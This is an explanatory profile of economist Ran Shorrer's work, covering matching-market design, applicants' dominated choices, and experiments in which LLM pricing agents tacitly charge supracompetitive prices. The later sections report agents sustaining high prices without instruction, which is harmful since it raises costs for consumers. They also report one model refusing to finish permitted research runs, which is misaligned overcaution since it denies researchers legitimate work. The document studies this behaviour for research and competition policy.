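# Ran Shorrer's research, from market design to the economic behaviour of AI agents

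## Who is Ran Shorrer, and how did he come to study AI?

Ran Shorrer is an associate professor of economics at Pennsylvania State University. He works on market design, the branch of economics that studies and designs the rules of markets, such as school admissions systems. Since late 2023 he has also run experiments on how large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, make economic decisions. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) reported the first of these experiments, in which two LLM-based pricing agents soon charged more than competing firms would, though nobody had told them to collude. That result matters to officials who enforce competition law. Shorrer (2025) wrote on the social network Bluesky that he had presented joint work with Fish and Gonczarowski at University College London that June, on a panel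 with speakers from the European Commission and the British, French and Greek competition authorities.

Shorrer earned a bachelor's degree in mathematics and economics in 2008 and a master's in economics, with a specialisation in rationality, in 2010, both from the Hebrew University. He received his doctorate in business economics from Harvard in 2015. These dates come from Penn State's *Ran Shorrer* page. He went to Penn State after his PhD, according to Harvard University's *Placement History*. His thesis advisers were the Nobel laureates Eric Maskin and Alvin Roth. Roth had helped to redesign the American clearinghouse that places new doctors in hospitals.

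The first half of Shorrer's thesis, *Essays on Indices and Matching* (2015), is about indices, and the second half is about matching. An index is a single number that stands in for something complicated. Investors, for instance, often judge a portfolio by its Sharpe ratio, the expected net return divided by its standard deviation. Shorrer asked which indices can safely guide people whose tastes differ. He required that anyone be able to accept or reject small gambles by comparing the index with a personal cut-off, added a weak condition on large gambles, and showed that in each of five settings essentially one index meets both requirements.

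### Deferred acceptance on a small example

Most markets use prices to decide who gets what, but market designers often work on markets where prices can't do this and some other rule has to turn people's wishes into an assignment. *The redesign of the medical intern assignment mechanism in Israel* (Roth and Shorrer, 2015) gives medical residencies, kidney exchange and places in New York's public schools as examples of matching markets, in which money plays no decisive role.

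The classic rule is deferred acceptance, which David Gale and Lloyd Shapley published in 1962. Applicants propose down their lists, and schools hold the best offers so far until no one proposes again. Take three applicants and three schools with one seat each:

| Applicant | Ranking | School | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | North, South, East | North | Ben, Ana, Cara |
| Ben | South, North, East | South | Ana, Ben, Cara |
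| Cara | North, East, South | East | Ana, Ben, Cara |

In the first round, Ana and Cara apply to North, and Ben applies to South. North prefers Ana, so it holds her application and rejects Cara's. South holds Ben's application. In the second round, Cara applies to East, which has no other applications and holds hers. Nobody is left to apply, so the matches become final, with Ana at North, Ben at South and Cara at East.

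This is a stable matching, an assignment in which no applicant and school would both prefer each other to what they have. Cara would rather be at North, but North would rather have Ana. If an official instead put Cara at North and Ana at East, Ana and North would prefer each other and have reason to make a private deal.

The procedure is also strategy-proof, meaning that no applicant can gain by submitting a false ranking. Lester Dubins and David Freedman proved this in 1981, and Roth in 1982. Cara, for example, loses nothing by trying North first, because East's acceptances aren't final until the procedure ends. If schools' first acceptances were final, an applicant who aimed high could find her second choice already full, so she might do better by submitting a false ranking.

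Schools have no such protection. If North reports that Ben is the only applicant it would take, it turns away Ana as well as Cara. Ana goes to South, which had only tentatively accepted Ben and drops him for her. Ben then goes to North. North gets its first choice, but Ana and Ben each get their second choice instead of their first. Economists call this truncation, in which a school keeps its true order but cuts the list short.

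Shorrer and the economist Peter Coles studied how much a participant on the receiving side should truncate their list. In markets with equal numbers on both sides and preferences drawn at random, if everyone else is truthful, the share of the list that a participant should cut approaches 100 per cent as the market grows. Truncating risks ending up unmatched, so a cautious participant cuts less. Participants should also cut less when they tend to want the same people, because there are then fewer stable matchings. If everyone on the receiving side agrees completely, there is only one stable matching, and truncation cannot help.

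These results are about an idealised market, and according to the thesis, the gain from cutting a list may be small even where the best amount to cut is large. They still matter for interpreting real data. A hospital that submits a short list may be saving the cost of interviews, or it may be leaving out acceptable candidates to get a better match, and you can't tell which from the list alone.

### The Israeli internship lottery

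Israeli medical graduates must spend a year as interns before they get a licence, and for most of them a lottery decides which of 23 hospitals they go to. Hospitals have no say. Until 2014 the students used what economists call random serial dictatorship, in which a draw puts the students in order and each in turn picks from the remaining places. For years they did this in an auditorium, with ID numbers drawn from a hat.

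Once the picking is over, no two students want to swap, since whichever chose earlier could have had the other's place. But before the draw, some students could gain by trading their chances of getting particular hospitals. Bronfman, Hassidim and colleagues (2015), in *Assigning Israeli medical graduates to internships*, explain this with an example of four students and four hospitals with one place each. All four students rank hospital A first and B second. Alice and Diane then prefer C to D, while Bob and Charlie prefer D to C.

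Under the old lottery, Alice has a 1/4 chance of A, 1/4 of B, 5/12 of C and 1/12 of D, her last choice. She gets D only when she picks last and Diane, picking just before her, takes C. Bob likewise has a 1/12 chance of C, his last choice. Alice can therefore trade her 1/12 chance of D for Bob's 1/12 chance of C. Each then has a 1/2 chance of their third choice and no chance of their last, and nobody else is worse off.

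The new method does this on a large scale. A computer first runs the old lottery many times on the students' submitted lists to estimate each student's chance of getting each hospital. A second program then trades these chances, within the hospitals' capacities, to make total satisfaction as high as possible without lowering any student's score. In the real draw that follows, two students might get the same place if each drew a hospital separately from their improved odds, so the designers used a theorem of Garrett Birkhoff and John von Neumann to build a single lottery over complete assignments that gives every student the right odds.

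In 2014, the new lottery gave 216 of the 496 students their first choice of hospital, 84 their second and 70 their third. The old lottery would have given 203 their first choice, 50 their second and 59 their third. In total, 370 students got one of their top three hospitals instead of 312, and the average student moved up 0.91 places. Before the change, 80 per cent of the students who voted on it (55 per cent of all students) were in favour.

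Shorrer did not design this system, but he and Roth wrote a useful commentary on it that identifies its drawback. Under the old lottery, a student could never do worse by ranking hospitals honestly. That is not quite true under the new one, because a student's list affects what the computer trades away. Roth and Shorrer doubted that this would become a problem in practice, but they wanted someone to keep watching for it.

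A second weakness is in the promise that no student loses by the trades. That promise depends on a satisfaction score, and the designers took the score's weights from a survey of about 70 interns and final-year students. Bronfman and colleagues admit that the score may serve some students badly, such as one who likes eight hospitals equally and hates all the others.

The commentary also described a market where both sides have preferences, the match between students and clinical psychology programmes in Israel, where some design work had already begun. Shorrer soon worked on that match himself. The *Ran I. Shorrer* page on the bibliography dblp lists a 2017 conference paper on its redesign, which he wrote with Avinatan Hassidim and Assaf Romm, two of the designers of the internship lottery. Through that work, he began to study the mistakes applicants make even when they can safely be honest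 about their preferences.

### Gonczarowski and the infinite markets

Yannai Gonczarowski, his co-author on the pricing experiments, works in both the economics and computer science departments at Harvard. The two were writing together by February 2014, when Coles, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2014) returned to truncation in *Strategic Behavior in Unbalanced Matching Markets*, this time studying markets with more participants on one side than the other. They found that participants on the longer side have much less reason to manipulate, but that this is not always true of the shorter side.

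Their next big project was pure theory. In *To Infinity and Beyond* (2019), Gonczarowski, Shorrer and Scott Duke Kominers, an economist at Harvard Business School, asked when a theorem about a finite market also holds for an infinite one. The question matters even though real markets are finite, because a result that holds only when there is a last agent or a first day may depend on little else.

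Their tool is compactness, a result from logic. Given an infinite collection of statements, each of finite length, if every finite selection can be true together, then so can the whole collection.

To use compactness, Shorrer and his coauthors rewrite a matching market as true-or-false statements. Each pair of an applicant and a school gets a variable that is true if the two are matched. Some statements rule out double matches. Others rule out private deals. For example, if Ana is not at South, then either she is at a school she likes better or South has an applicant it likes better. Even if Ana's list never ends, only finitely many schools rank above South on it, so the statement is finite. Any finite set of these statements involves finitely many applicants and schools, and Gale and Shapley showed that such a market has a stable matching. Compactness then gives a stable matching for the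 infinite market, without a new proof about matching.

Tamás Fleiner's work from 2003 had already shown that a stable matching exists in infinite markets. Gonczarowski and colleagues proved the more surprising result that strategy-proofness also holds in them. Standard proofs of strategy-proofness rely on the theorem that the same participants go unmatched in every stable matching, which fails in infinite markets. This suggests that strategy-proofness is the more robust of the two properties. Gonczarowski and colleagues also applied their method to a model in which schools hire teachers year after year, and could drop the artificial "period 0" from which an earlier proof had started.

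Shorrer and his co-authors acknowledge that some properties can only be expressed in infinitely long statements, where compactness doesn't help. Yunseo Choi later showed that certain classical results on efficiency fail in infinite markets, because chains of beneficial trades can go on forever. *Theoretical Economics* published the paper in May 2025, according to Penn State, six years after the first draft.

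### From markets to language models

That paper is not about AI. The AI work started at the end of 2023 with a third collaborator, Sara Fish, a doctoral student in applied mathematics at Harvard. Gonczarowski is her adviser, according to the Kempner Institute's *Sara Fish* page. The papers Fish lists cover both market design and AI, including one on a matching problem and two on the use of generative AI in collective decisions.

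In their paper's acknowledgements, Fish and colleagues thank the organisers of a 2023 meeting on new directions in market design for "creating an environment that inspired this research". The National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), an American research organisation, held the meeting. The first version of the paper dates from January 2024. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, which all make language models, supported the research.

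Shorrer and his co-authors say they chose language models because of a gap in earlier work on pricing software. In 2020, Emilio Calvano and colleagues had shown that simple programs that learn by trial and error can end up charging high prices without being told to. Sceptics replied that few firms would use such programs, because they need long and costly training and a rival can easily exploit them. A language model is already trained and can handle many kinds of task, so Shorrer and his co-authors wanted to know whether it would also end up charging high prices, and do so faster.

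To test that, they needed LLM agents. An LLM agent is a large language model set up to take repeated actions, such as setting a price, towards a goal stated in words. A language model by itself only answers text with text, so the experimenters use a program to run it in a loop. Each round, the program sends the model its goal and a record of events so far, takes a price from the reply, calculates the resulting sales, and adds them to the record. One run of the pricing experiment has 300 rounds. The goal, stated in everyday language, is long-term profit, and the model gets no formula for how customers respond to prices.

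Fish and colleagues treated language models as "a completely new kind of economic agent", whose behaviour deserves study for its own sake, whereas some economists had proposed them as cheap stand-ins for human subjects. An experimenter can also reset a model to any earlier moment, change one thing and run it forward again, which is impossible with a human subject.

Shorrer still works on market design alongside his AI research. In February 2025 the *American Economic Review* published his paper with S. Nageeb Ali on how people should choose a set of schools to apply to. The same month he, Kevin He and Mengjia Xia posted a laboratory study of what people expect AI to choose for them. In March he released a set of economic tests for LLM agents, again with Fish and Gonczarowski.

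## What did he find about how people apply to schools and programmes?

Shorrer has studied whether applicants report their true preferences when lying can't help them, and whether they choose sensibly where to apply. Deferred acceptance makes it safe for applicants to be honest, but they still have to believe that and act on it. When a form has room for only a few schools, even an honest applicant must decide which ones to leave out.

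### The psychology match

His main evidence on applicants' honesty comes from the Israeli psychology match. Before 2014, departments phoned applicants with offers on three agreed dates, and an offer in the last round often expired when the call ended. An applicant still waiting for her favourite programme had to decide whether to accept one she liked less or risk waiting. A version of deferred acceptance then replaced the phone calls, and about 970 people used it in each of its first two years.

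Some programmes had a few places with a scholarship, and applicants ranked these separately from the same programme's unfunded places. The designers wanted applicants to be able to rank programme A with a scholarship first, then programme B, then A without a scholarship. The scholarships carried some prestige and no obligations, and for master's students they ranged from about $2,000 to $23,000 a year. The system kept the lists secret, so ranking a scholarship place could not make an applicant look greedy.

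Under these rules, ranking an unfunded place above the funded place in the same programme is a dominated choice, meaning that it can never do better than some alternative and may do worse. Here, the alternative is to put the funded place just above the unfunded one. If the department offers the applicant the scholarship, she gets the same training plus the money. If it doesn't, her application moves on to the unfunded place, where her chances are the same as if she had ranked it above the funded one. Leaving the funded place off the list is a mistake for the same reason.

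In *The Limits of Incentives in Economic Matching Procedures* (2021), Hassidim, Romm and Shorrer found that applicants often ranked a funded place below an unfunded one at the same programme, or omitted the funded place. The counts are in their 2016 working paper, *"Strategic" Behavior in a Strategy-proof Environment*. Over two years, 704 lists included an unfunded place at a programme that also had funded ones. Of these, 137 (19.5 per cent) contained one of the two mistakes, which were about equally common. The applicants were all psychology graduates, and every email and letter about the match had advised them to rank honestly.

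The true rate of misreporting is probably higher, because a list that puts the wrong programme first can't be distinguished from a truthful one. In a telephone survey after the 2015 match, 59 of 292 respondents said they had ranked some programme higher or lower than they liked it, and only 18 of those 59 had made the visible mistake with funding. In his 2020 blog post *incentive compatibility is not enough*, Roth wrote that he thought the study was the first to find applicants systematically misreporting their preferences in a labour market clearinghouse of this kind.

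Weaker applicants made the mistake more often. About 15 per cent of the sample were applicants whom no programme was willing to admit, and they were more than twice as likely to make it as the rest. Among survey respondents with above-average scores on the psychology admissions test, the mistake became rarer as scores rose. Men and women made it at similar rates.

Hassidim and colleagues corrected the lists and reran the match to find out what the mistakes cost, counting each person once even if they had applied in both years. When they moved each funded place to just above the unfunded one, 3 of the 130 applicants who had erred gained a scholarship. When they moved it to the top of the list, 10 did. Each of the three had lost at least $2,050 a year. Most of the others lost nothing, because they would not have won a scholarship anyway.

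### Why turn down free money?

Careless clicking doesn't explain the mistake well. A pop-up warned anyone who had ranked only some of a programme's options, and fewer than 4 per cent of the survey respondents who had made the mistake mentioned a technical problem.

Hassidim and colleagues favour the explanation that applicants misunderstood the rules. In an anonymous survey after the 2014 match, 18 per cent of respondents said there was a strategic advantage in ranking programmes where they had a better chance, even though the question included a reminder that there was none. Most of them couldn't explain what the advantage was. In the 2015 survey, people who had made the mistake usually said that their chances were slim or that they wanted to improve their odds. A bachelor's degree in psychology doesn't qualify anyone to practise, so an applicant who wrongly believes that asking for a scholarship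 could even slightly hurt her chances of admission may well give it up, which is reasonable given her belief.

Distrust of the system is harder to measure because survey answers about the mistake are unreliable. Of the 53 respondents who had made the visible mistake, 29 admitted it, 17 denied it and most of the rest refused to answer. Only three respondents attributed the mistake to misunderstanding or mistrusting the system. Researchers who interviewed parents about school choice in Denver and New Orleans found that many had heard the advice to rank honestly but few trusted it.

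A dislike of scholarships could explain some of these mistakes but not all of them, because people who disliked scholarships would not want one at any programme. Of the 289 lists that covered several programmes offering places both with and without a scholarship, 55 contained the mistake. In 24 of those, the applicant put the funded place higher at one programme but not at another, which rules out a consistent dislike of scholarships for them but not for the other 31. Some people may also leave out a long shot to spare themselves disappointment. Bnaya Dreyfuss, Ori Heffetz and Matthew Rabin argued in 2019 that this kind of loss aversion may help explain seemingly dominated choices. Hassidim and colleagues thought it implausible in the psychology match but could not exclude it.

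The remaining possibility is that people take less care when they expect to be turned down. To test this, Hassidim and colleagues used data from a laboratory experiment by the economist Shengwu Li. Groups of four people ranked four cash prizes, and the person with the highest priority score got the first pick. Everyone saw their own score before ranking. The right order was from the largest prize to the smallest, but 29 per cent of the lists had the prizes in a different order. People with the lowest score were about 37 percentage points more likely to get the order wrong than people with the highest. Li assigned the scores at random, so the gap can't be due to ability. Someone who expects to pick last has little reason to think hard about the list, but a wrong list still cost 21 cents on average, in a game that paid about 64 cents a round.

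Hungarian college admissions provide the same test with much more at stake. In *Dominated Choices in a Strategically Simple College Admissions Environment*, Shorrer and Sóvágó (2023) used administrative data to show that 11 per cent of applicants did not ask for a tuition waiver, even though asking was free. Between 12.3 and 18.7 per cent of these dominated choices lost the applicant a waiver she would have won, at an average cost of $6,600. The average loss across all the dominated choices was roughly $800 to $1,200.

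To test whether selectivity causes the mistakes, Shorrer and Sándor Sóvágó used a reform that made waivers harder to get in some programmes. An earlier draft of their paper, *Obvious Mistakes in a Strategically Simple College Admissions Environment*, reports that the rate of mistakes quadrupled after the reform. Among people who had applied to several programmes, they also found more mistakes where waivers were more selective. The published version, *Dominated choices under deferred acceptance mechanism* (2024), concludes that dominated choices respond to economic incentives.

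It takes both confusion and low stakes to explain all of this. Someone who wrongly thinks that asking for a waiver has a downside will still ask when her chances are good, but not when they are poor. Low stakes alone don't explain why people fail to ask, because even a small chance of a waiver is worth a request that has no downside. And a fixed misunderstanding of the rules wouldn't by itself make people err more when waivers become scarcer.

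According to an abstract of the Hungarian study from the Tinbergen Institute, a Dutch centre for economic research, costly mistakes moved waivers from richer students to poorer ones and raised the number of people attending college. Reformers often defend strategy-proof systems by arguing that they protect families who can't afford expert advice. In Hungary the mistakes that remained happened to favour poorer students, so correcting them would not necessarily make admissions more equal.

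### Choosing two schools out of three

An applicant who ranks schools honestly must still decide which ones to list when the number she can list is limited. Suppose she may apply to two of three schools. School A is worth 100 to her and admits 40 per cent of applicants, B is worth 80 and admits 50 per cent, and C is worth 30 and admits 90 per cent.

If the schools decide independently, A gives her a 40 per cent chance of 100, which is worth 40. In the other 60 per cent of cases she needs her second school. B then admits her half the time, adding 0.6 × 0.5 × 80 = 24, while C would add only 0.6 × 0.9 × 30 = 16.2, so she should apply to A and B.

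Now suppose all three schools use the same exam. A takes the top 40 per cent, B the top 50 and C the top 90. If A rejects her, she is outside the top 40 per cent, so B will take her only if she ranks between 40 and 50. B therefore adds 0.1 × 80 = 8. C will take her if she ranks anywhere between 40 and 90, so it adds 0.5 × 30 = 15. She should apply to A and C.

| Applications | Expected value, independent decisions | Expected value, one common score |
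|---|---|---|
| A and B | 64 | 48 |
| A and C | 56.2 | 55 |
| B and C | 53.5 | 52 |

She can now infer more about her chances at the other schools from a rejection by A, although no school has become harder to get into. After that rejection, her chance at B is one in six instead of one in two, while her chance at C falls only from 90 to 83 per cent.

School counsellors have long told students to mix "reach" schools, where admission is unlikely, with "match" and "safety" schools. Economists had trouble justifying this advice. The standard model, which Hector Chade and Lones Smith published in 2006, assumes that admissions decisions are independent and implies that applicants should never apply to safety schools. Shorrer told the American Economic Association, in *Diversifying college applications* (2026), that he got the idea for a different model at a seminar by Kehinde Ajayi on high school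 admissions in Ghana. Students there apply before they take the national exam that decides where they get in.

Ali and Shorrer, in *Hedging When Applying* (2025), assume that a single score determines every decision. They show that an applicant who can send more applications should spread them in both directions, adding schools that are more selective and schools that are less so. Their argument has two halves:

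- A backup matters only if the schools above it have said no, so she should choose it as if they already had. That is bad news about her score, and it pushes her towards safer schools.
- A top choice matters only if she clears the bar for her backup, since otherwise every school rejects her. Having something to fall back on makes a gamble more attractive, and it pushes her towards reaches.

In Ali and Shorrer's example, the best single application is to the match school, but the best pair is the reach and the safety. So starting with the best single school and adding others may not produce the best list. Ali and Shorrer provide a method that avoids checking every combination. There are more than 1.5 million ways to choose four colleges from 80, but their method needs about 2,240 steps.

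A single common score is an extreme assumption, because luck in essays and interviews differs from school to school. Ali and Shorrer also analyse a case in which each school sees the common score plus its own noise. As long as the common score has any weight and there are enough schools to choose from, the best list of two or more schools still includes a reach and a safety.

The same logic explains why it helps to hear back early. An applicant who can apply to one school, wait for the answer and then apply to another does as well with two applications as with three sent together, because she can start in the middle and move up or down. An earlier draft, *The College Portfolio Problem* (Ali and Shorrer, 2021), concluded that at American colleges, early action, which lets a student apply early without committing to attend, is worth almost as much as doubling her number of applications, while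 early decision, which commits her, is worth much less.

### Do people see the connection?

Some of the choices applicants actually make look like mistakes. British students, for example, choose a "firm" offer and an "insurance" offer, usually before they know their exam results. A review found that 42 per cent of those applying before their results picked an insurance offer with conditions at least as demanding as the firm one, which makes it almost useless as insurance. Among the top 5 per cent of students in Kenya's 2004 records, 36 per cent listed a second-choice school that was more selective than their first.

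Lists like these can't show what the students were thinking, so Rees-Jones, Shorrer and Tergiman (2020), in *Correlation Neglect in Student-to-School Matching*, ran experiments that controlled the value of each school. They suspected correlation neglect, the mistake of treating connected events as independent. In the example above, a student with this bias would expect 64 from applying to A and B but would actually get 48.

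In the first experiment, 165 students at Penn State applied to two of three imaginary colleges that paid them $10, $5 and $2.50. In one version, each student had a single score from 0 to 99 for all three colleges, which required 50, 45 and 0. In the other, each college drew its own score, and the requirements were 50, 90 and 0. Both versions give the same odds, because a student rejected by the $10 college has a 10 per cent chance at the $5 college in either one. Applying to the $10 and $5 colleges is worth $5.25 on average, and applying to the $10 and $2.50 colleges is worth $6.25.

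With separate scores, 10.9 per cent of students applied to the top two colleges, compared with 48.5 per cent with a common score. Across all nine pairs of scenarios, the figures were 23.4 and 43.5 per cent. Love of risk doesn't explain this, because students chose the safer option 87 per cent of the time when the experimenters offered the same odds as plain lotteries. In one common-score scenario, the best college required a score of 50 and the second required 55, so a student rejected by the best college had no chance at the second. More than a quarter of students still applied to both.

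Rees-Jones and colleagues also gave the students an existing test of correlation neglect, in which people estimate a number from several reports that partly repeat the same information. Students who did worse on the test switched more often between the two versions. This is the weakest part of the study, because the analysis leaves out the 40 per cent of students whose scores fell outside the meaningful range. The researchers had not planned to exclude them, and the link is weaker when they are included.

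A later online experiment with 165 people is more convincing. This time the computer drew the colleges' requirements at random, separately from whether the scores were common or independent. Someone maximising expected earnings would have applied to the top two colleges 22 percentage points more often when scores were independent, but the actual difference was 3 points. Even when scores were common, people's choices fitted the odds for independent scores.

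The psychology applicants gave up on long shots too easily, while these students were too hopeful about them. Both groups had trouble seeing that a lower entry on a list counts only after everything above it has failed. In the psychology match, this means applicants lose nothing by including a long shot. On a short list with a common exam, it can make a second long shot nearly useless.

### What designers can do about it

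Rees-Jones and Shorrer (2023) reviewed this kind of evidence in *Behavioral Economics in Education Market Design*. Market designers had usually assumed that people behave optimally. When participants don't, a strategy-proof procedure is not enough, and the designer also has to consider how people will understand it.

Better explanation is the cheapest remedy, and Rees-Jones and colleagues tested five forms of it on 1,999 people online. Without help, 37.2 per cent applied to the top two colleges when both used the same score, against 20.6 per cent when the scores were independent. Showing people the odds that followed from their list, and letting them revise it, left the same-score figure almost unchanged at 37.6 per cent. Extra practice lowered it only to 33.6 per cent. A short text modelled on British admissions advice worked best, lowering it to 28.0 per cent. It told people to treat their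 second choice as a backup and explained when they would end up there. This removed about half of the effect, so Rees-Jones and colleagues recommend such wording, though a large problem remains.

Designers could instead look for a procedure whose safety is easier to see. Li defined a stricter standard, obvious strategy-proofness, under which honesty is safe even for someone who can't reason through what would happen in each case. The psychology study prompted Itai Ashlagi and Gonczarowski to ask whether deferred acceptance could meet this standard, and they proved that in general it can't.

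Letting students list more schools would spare them much of the forecasting, since with no limit they could rank every school they like. Designers could also make admissions less correlated, for instance by breaking ties with a separate lottery at each school instead of one for the whole city. But correlated admissions, such as those based on a common score, may leave applicants better off even if they make the application harder to fill in. Ali told the American Economic Association that he, Shorrer and Salvador Candelas have a new paper in which correlation helps applicants overall, because colleges then have to compete harder for students and more people get into schools they prefer.

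This is also a problem for researchers who use these lists to estimate what students want. Many studies assume that students rank honestly under deferred acceptance, then use the resulting estimates to judge new policies. Applying that assumption to the Israeli lists would lead researchers to conclude that about one in five applicants would rather not have a scholarship.

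## What happened when he and his co-authors let language models set prices?

In the main experiment, two firms sell similar products for 300 periods, and each leaves its pricing to an agent that runs on OpenAI's GPT-4. In each period, the agents set their prices at the same time, and then each sees both prices and its own sales and profit. The agents can't send each other messages, and their instructions don't indicate that the competitor is also a computer.

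GPT-4 has no memory between requests, so Fish and colleagues gave each agent a file for plans and a file for insights. The agent rewrote both files every period and read them at the start of the next. It also received the last 100 periods of market data. In a trial with only one firm, GPT-4 found the most profitable price in all 12 runs with these files, but in only 6 of 12 when the experimenters wiped them between periods. They had chosen GPT-4 after a similar trial in which it was the only one of five models to find that price. Claude 2.1, an Anthropic model, refused to finish two of its three runs, once on the grounds that its advice might help manipulate prices.

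The instructions came in two versions, the profit wording and the undercutting wording. Both made long-run profit the top priority and told the agent to explore different strategies. The profit wording also told the agent not to do anything that undermines profitability. The undercutting wording suggested trying risky or aggressive prices to gather data, and noted that charging less than the competitor usually increases sales.

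Neither version mentions collusion, retaliation or price wars. Fish and colleagues ran each version 21 times, in December 2023 and January 2024.

Shorrer and his co-authors reused the market from a 2020 study by Calvano and colleagues, but replaced its pricing programs with language models. The original programs used Q-learning, a method that keeps a running estimate of what each action is worth. The replacement let Shorrer and his co-authors test whether high prices depended on Q-learning's long training.

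### The temptation to undercut

In this market each unit costs 1 to make. With the paper's parameters, a product priced at p has an appeal of e^(4(2 − p)), which shrinks quickly as the price rises. A firm's sales are then

sales = 100 × own appeal ÷ (own appeal + rival's appeal + 1)

where the 1 stands for the option of buying nothing. If both firms charge 1.47, each product has an appeal of 8.33, so each firm sells 100 × 8.33 ÷ 17.66 = 47.2 units. It makes 0.47 on each, for a profit of 22.2. The other rows work the same way:

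| Firm 1's price | Firm 2's price | Firm 1's profit | Firm 2's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.47 | 1.47 | 22.2 | 22.2 |
| 1.92 | 1.92 | 33.7 | 33.7 |
| 1.60 | 1.92 | 40.5 | 17.3 |

At the Nash price of 1.47, neither firm can gain by changing its own price in a single period. Economists call any price above that supracompetitive. A single owner of both firms would choose the monopoly price of 1.92.

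If two firms both charge 1.92, either can gain 6.8 for one period by cutting its price to 1.60, which roughly halves its rival's profit. The usual explanation for why prices stay high anyway is that firms expect a cut to reduce their later profits. If the cut sends both prices back to 1.47, the firm that made it loses 11.5 in every later period, so a single such period more than cancels the gain. Firms that understand this can keep prices high without talking to each other, which economists call tacit collusion.

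### What the agents charged

Over the last 50 periods, both wordings led to prices above the competitive level. The undercutting wording led to an average price of 1.69, about halfway between the Nash and monopoly prices. The profit wording led to substantially higher prices, sometimes above 1.92, and total profits close to the most the two firms could have earned together.

Fish and colleagues asked fresh agents whether charging less than a competitor typically sells more, and agents with either wording said yes 20 times out of 20. The undercutting wording therefore probably didn't teach the agents anything new about demand.

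Prices stayed high when demand varied at random and when one firm had the better product. They also stayed high when the firms' agents had differently worded instructions, although the agent with the undercutting wording then charged less and earned more. The experimenters also told agents to prefer early profits to later ones. That should weaken tacit collusion, because the threat of future losses becomes less of a deterrent, but the average price was again 1.69. Oddly, the agents mentioned price wars in their plans 1.7 times as often as under the original undercutting wording.

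In February 2026 they repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2, a much newer OpenAI model, using only the profit wording. The average price was 1.79 and the average profit 27.19. Two firms that both charged a steady 1.79 would have earned about 32 each, so the runs probably varied a lot, and some prices must have been too high or too far apart to earn that much. The newer model still priced well above the Nash level, but its profit fell further short of the monopoly level than GPT-4's had.

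The auction results depend even more on wording. Two agents bid repeatedly for an item worth the same to both, and the winner pays its own bid. In the one-period equilibrium, both bid the full value and earn nothing. Agents earned an average of 11.5 per cent of the item's value when their instructions stressed that lower bids mean lower payments, and 0.6 per cent when the instructions stressed that higher bids win more often. Even 11.5 per cent is far below full collusion, in which both agents would bid almost nothing and each would earn about half the item's value on average.

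### Do price-war warnings raise prices?

The agents' plans may help explain the high prices. Only 239 of the 88,419 sentences in them mentioned a price war, but software that compares meanings classed 221 of those as closer to avoiding one than to starting one. About 60 per cent of the 221 came from runs with the profit wording.

What a model writes does not necessarily drive its choices, so Fish and colleagues devised a test they call implantation. They reset a finished run to an early period, replaced the agent's plans with a warning about price wars, erased its insights, and let it set a price. One warning told it to "avoid constantly undercutting the competitor prices". Testing three warnings across 42 runs, two agents and 12 periods gave 3,024 observations. Prices were on average 0.039 higher than in the original runs, about 4 per cent of the monopoly markup of 0.92.

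Erasing the insights could have moved prices by itself, but that is unlikely to explain the whole effect. In a second round of implants with the same erasure, sentences in favour of undercutting lowered prices by 0.038 over 4,032 observations. So the text in the plans does affect the price. It is harder to say how much of the overall rise comes from worries about price wars, because each test measured only the next price.

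Fish and colleagues also looked for reward and punishment in the agents' prices. Under the profit wording, an agent charged about 0.010 less when its rival had charged 0.10 less the period before. Under the undercutting wording, it charged 0.002 less. Prices were also sticky, especially under the profit wording, so a response faded over several periods. Fish and colleagues conclude that the agents' behaviour is consistent with punishing price cuts and rewarding increases.

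The direction fits, but the punishment looks very mild. Suppose a firm cuts its price from 1.92 to 1.60 and stays there. On the estimates for the profit wording, its rival would lower its price by about 0.03 in the next period and by about 0.06 in the long run. The firm that cut would keep earning about 38 a period, up from 33.7 before the cut. These estimates average over ordinary price movements, and a large cut might provoke a much harsher response. Still, they suggest that the agents held back from cuts that would have raised their profits. The mixed-wording runs also suggest this, since the agent that charged less earned more.

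### Is this collusion?

The models' pricing counts as algorithmic collusion under the definition that Fish and colleagues take from Ibrahim Abada and colleagues. That definition covers supracompetitive outcomes produced by learning algorithms that were not designed to produce them, and it requires no agreement or threat. The evidence for collusion is much weaker if the word is reserved for prices held up by credible punishment.

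Other researchers disagree more about whether to call this "algorithmic collusion" than about the prices themselves. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) reproduced the high prices with a similar agent in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, but avoid the term because collusion has a specific meaning in competition law. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) keep the term in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* and argue that high prices harm consumers whatever process produced them.

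High prices can also arise without any threat. Cao and Hu (2026), in *LLM Collusion*, study a mathematical model in which two sellers take advice from the same language model, and its developer retrains it on the results. If the language model's advice follows its internal leaning closely enough, both sellers tend to get the same recommendation, and either high or low prices can become self-sustaining. If the advice is noisier, only competitive pricing survives in the long run. Fish and colleagues had ruled this channel out of their experiment, because OpenAI did not train on their agents' requests, and they left it as an open question. Cao and Hu's paper has also circulated as *Collusive Pricing Under LLM* and *Supracompetitive Pricing Under AI Monoculture*.

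The best evidence against the punishment explanation comes from *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026), which put four firms in the same kind of market. Lee used the cheapest model from each of four providers, with reasoning set as low as possible. Every Gemini agent opened at 3.00 and every Claude agent at 2.50. Their prices fell for about 30 periods and then mostly stopped moving. After that, an agent newly undercut by a rival lowered its own price in the next period only about one time in five.

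In 4 of the 20 all-Gemini markets, prices froze at 3.00, where each firm earned less than half what it would have earned at the Nash price. The agents' notes described this as a stable cooperative equilibrium, but a competent cartel would have charged far less. Lee's results in these markets look more like inertia after a high starting price than collusion, though larger models that reason at length may behave differently.

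### Other models, more firms and less information

Lee's results also show how much depends on the model. With four firms, the Nash price is 1.33 and the monopoly price 2.05. The third column below gives the share of the extra profit from monopoly pricing that the firms captured:

| Models in the market | Average price | Share of extra monopoly profit | Runs that settled, of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
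| Four Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.91 | 79% | 19 |
| Four Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 2.29 | 72% | 19 |
| Four DeepSeek Flash | 1.51 | 24% | 14 |
| Four GPT-5 nano | 2.62 | −15% | 0 |
| One of each | 1.41 | 2% | 5 |

The GPT-5 nano agents charged the most, but their prices drifted above the monopoly level and drove away so many customers that they earned less than competing firms would have. Mixing models did not reliably lower prices. Two Gemini and two Claude firms together captured 92 per cent of the extra profit, more than firms using either model alone. Only the market with one firm of each kind was clearly less collusive than the single-model average.

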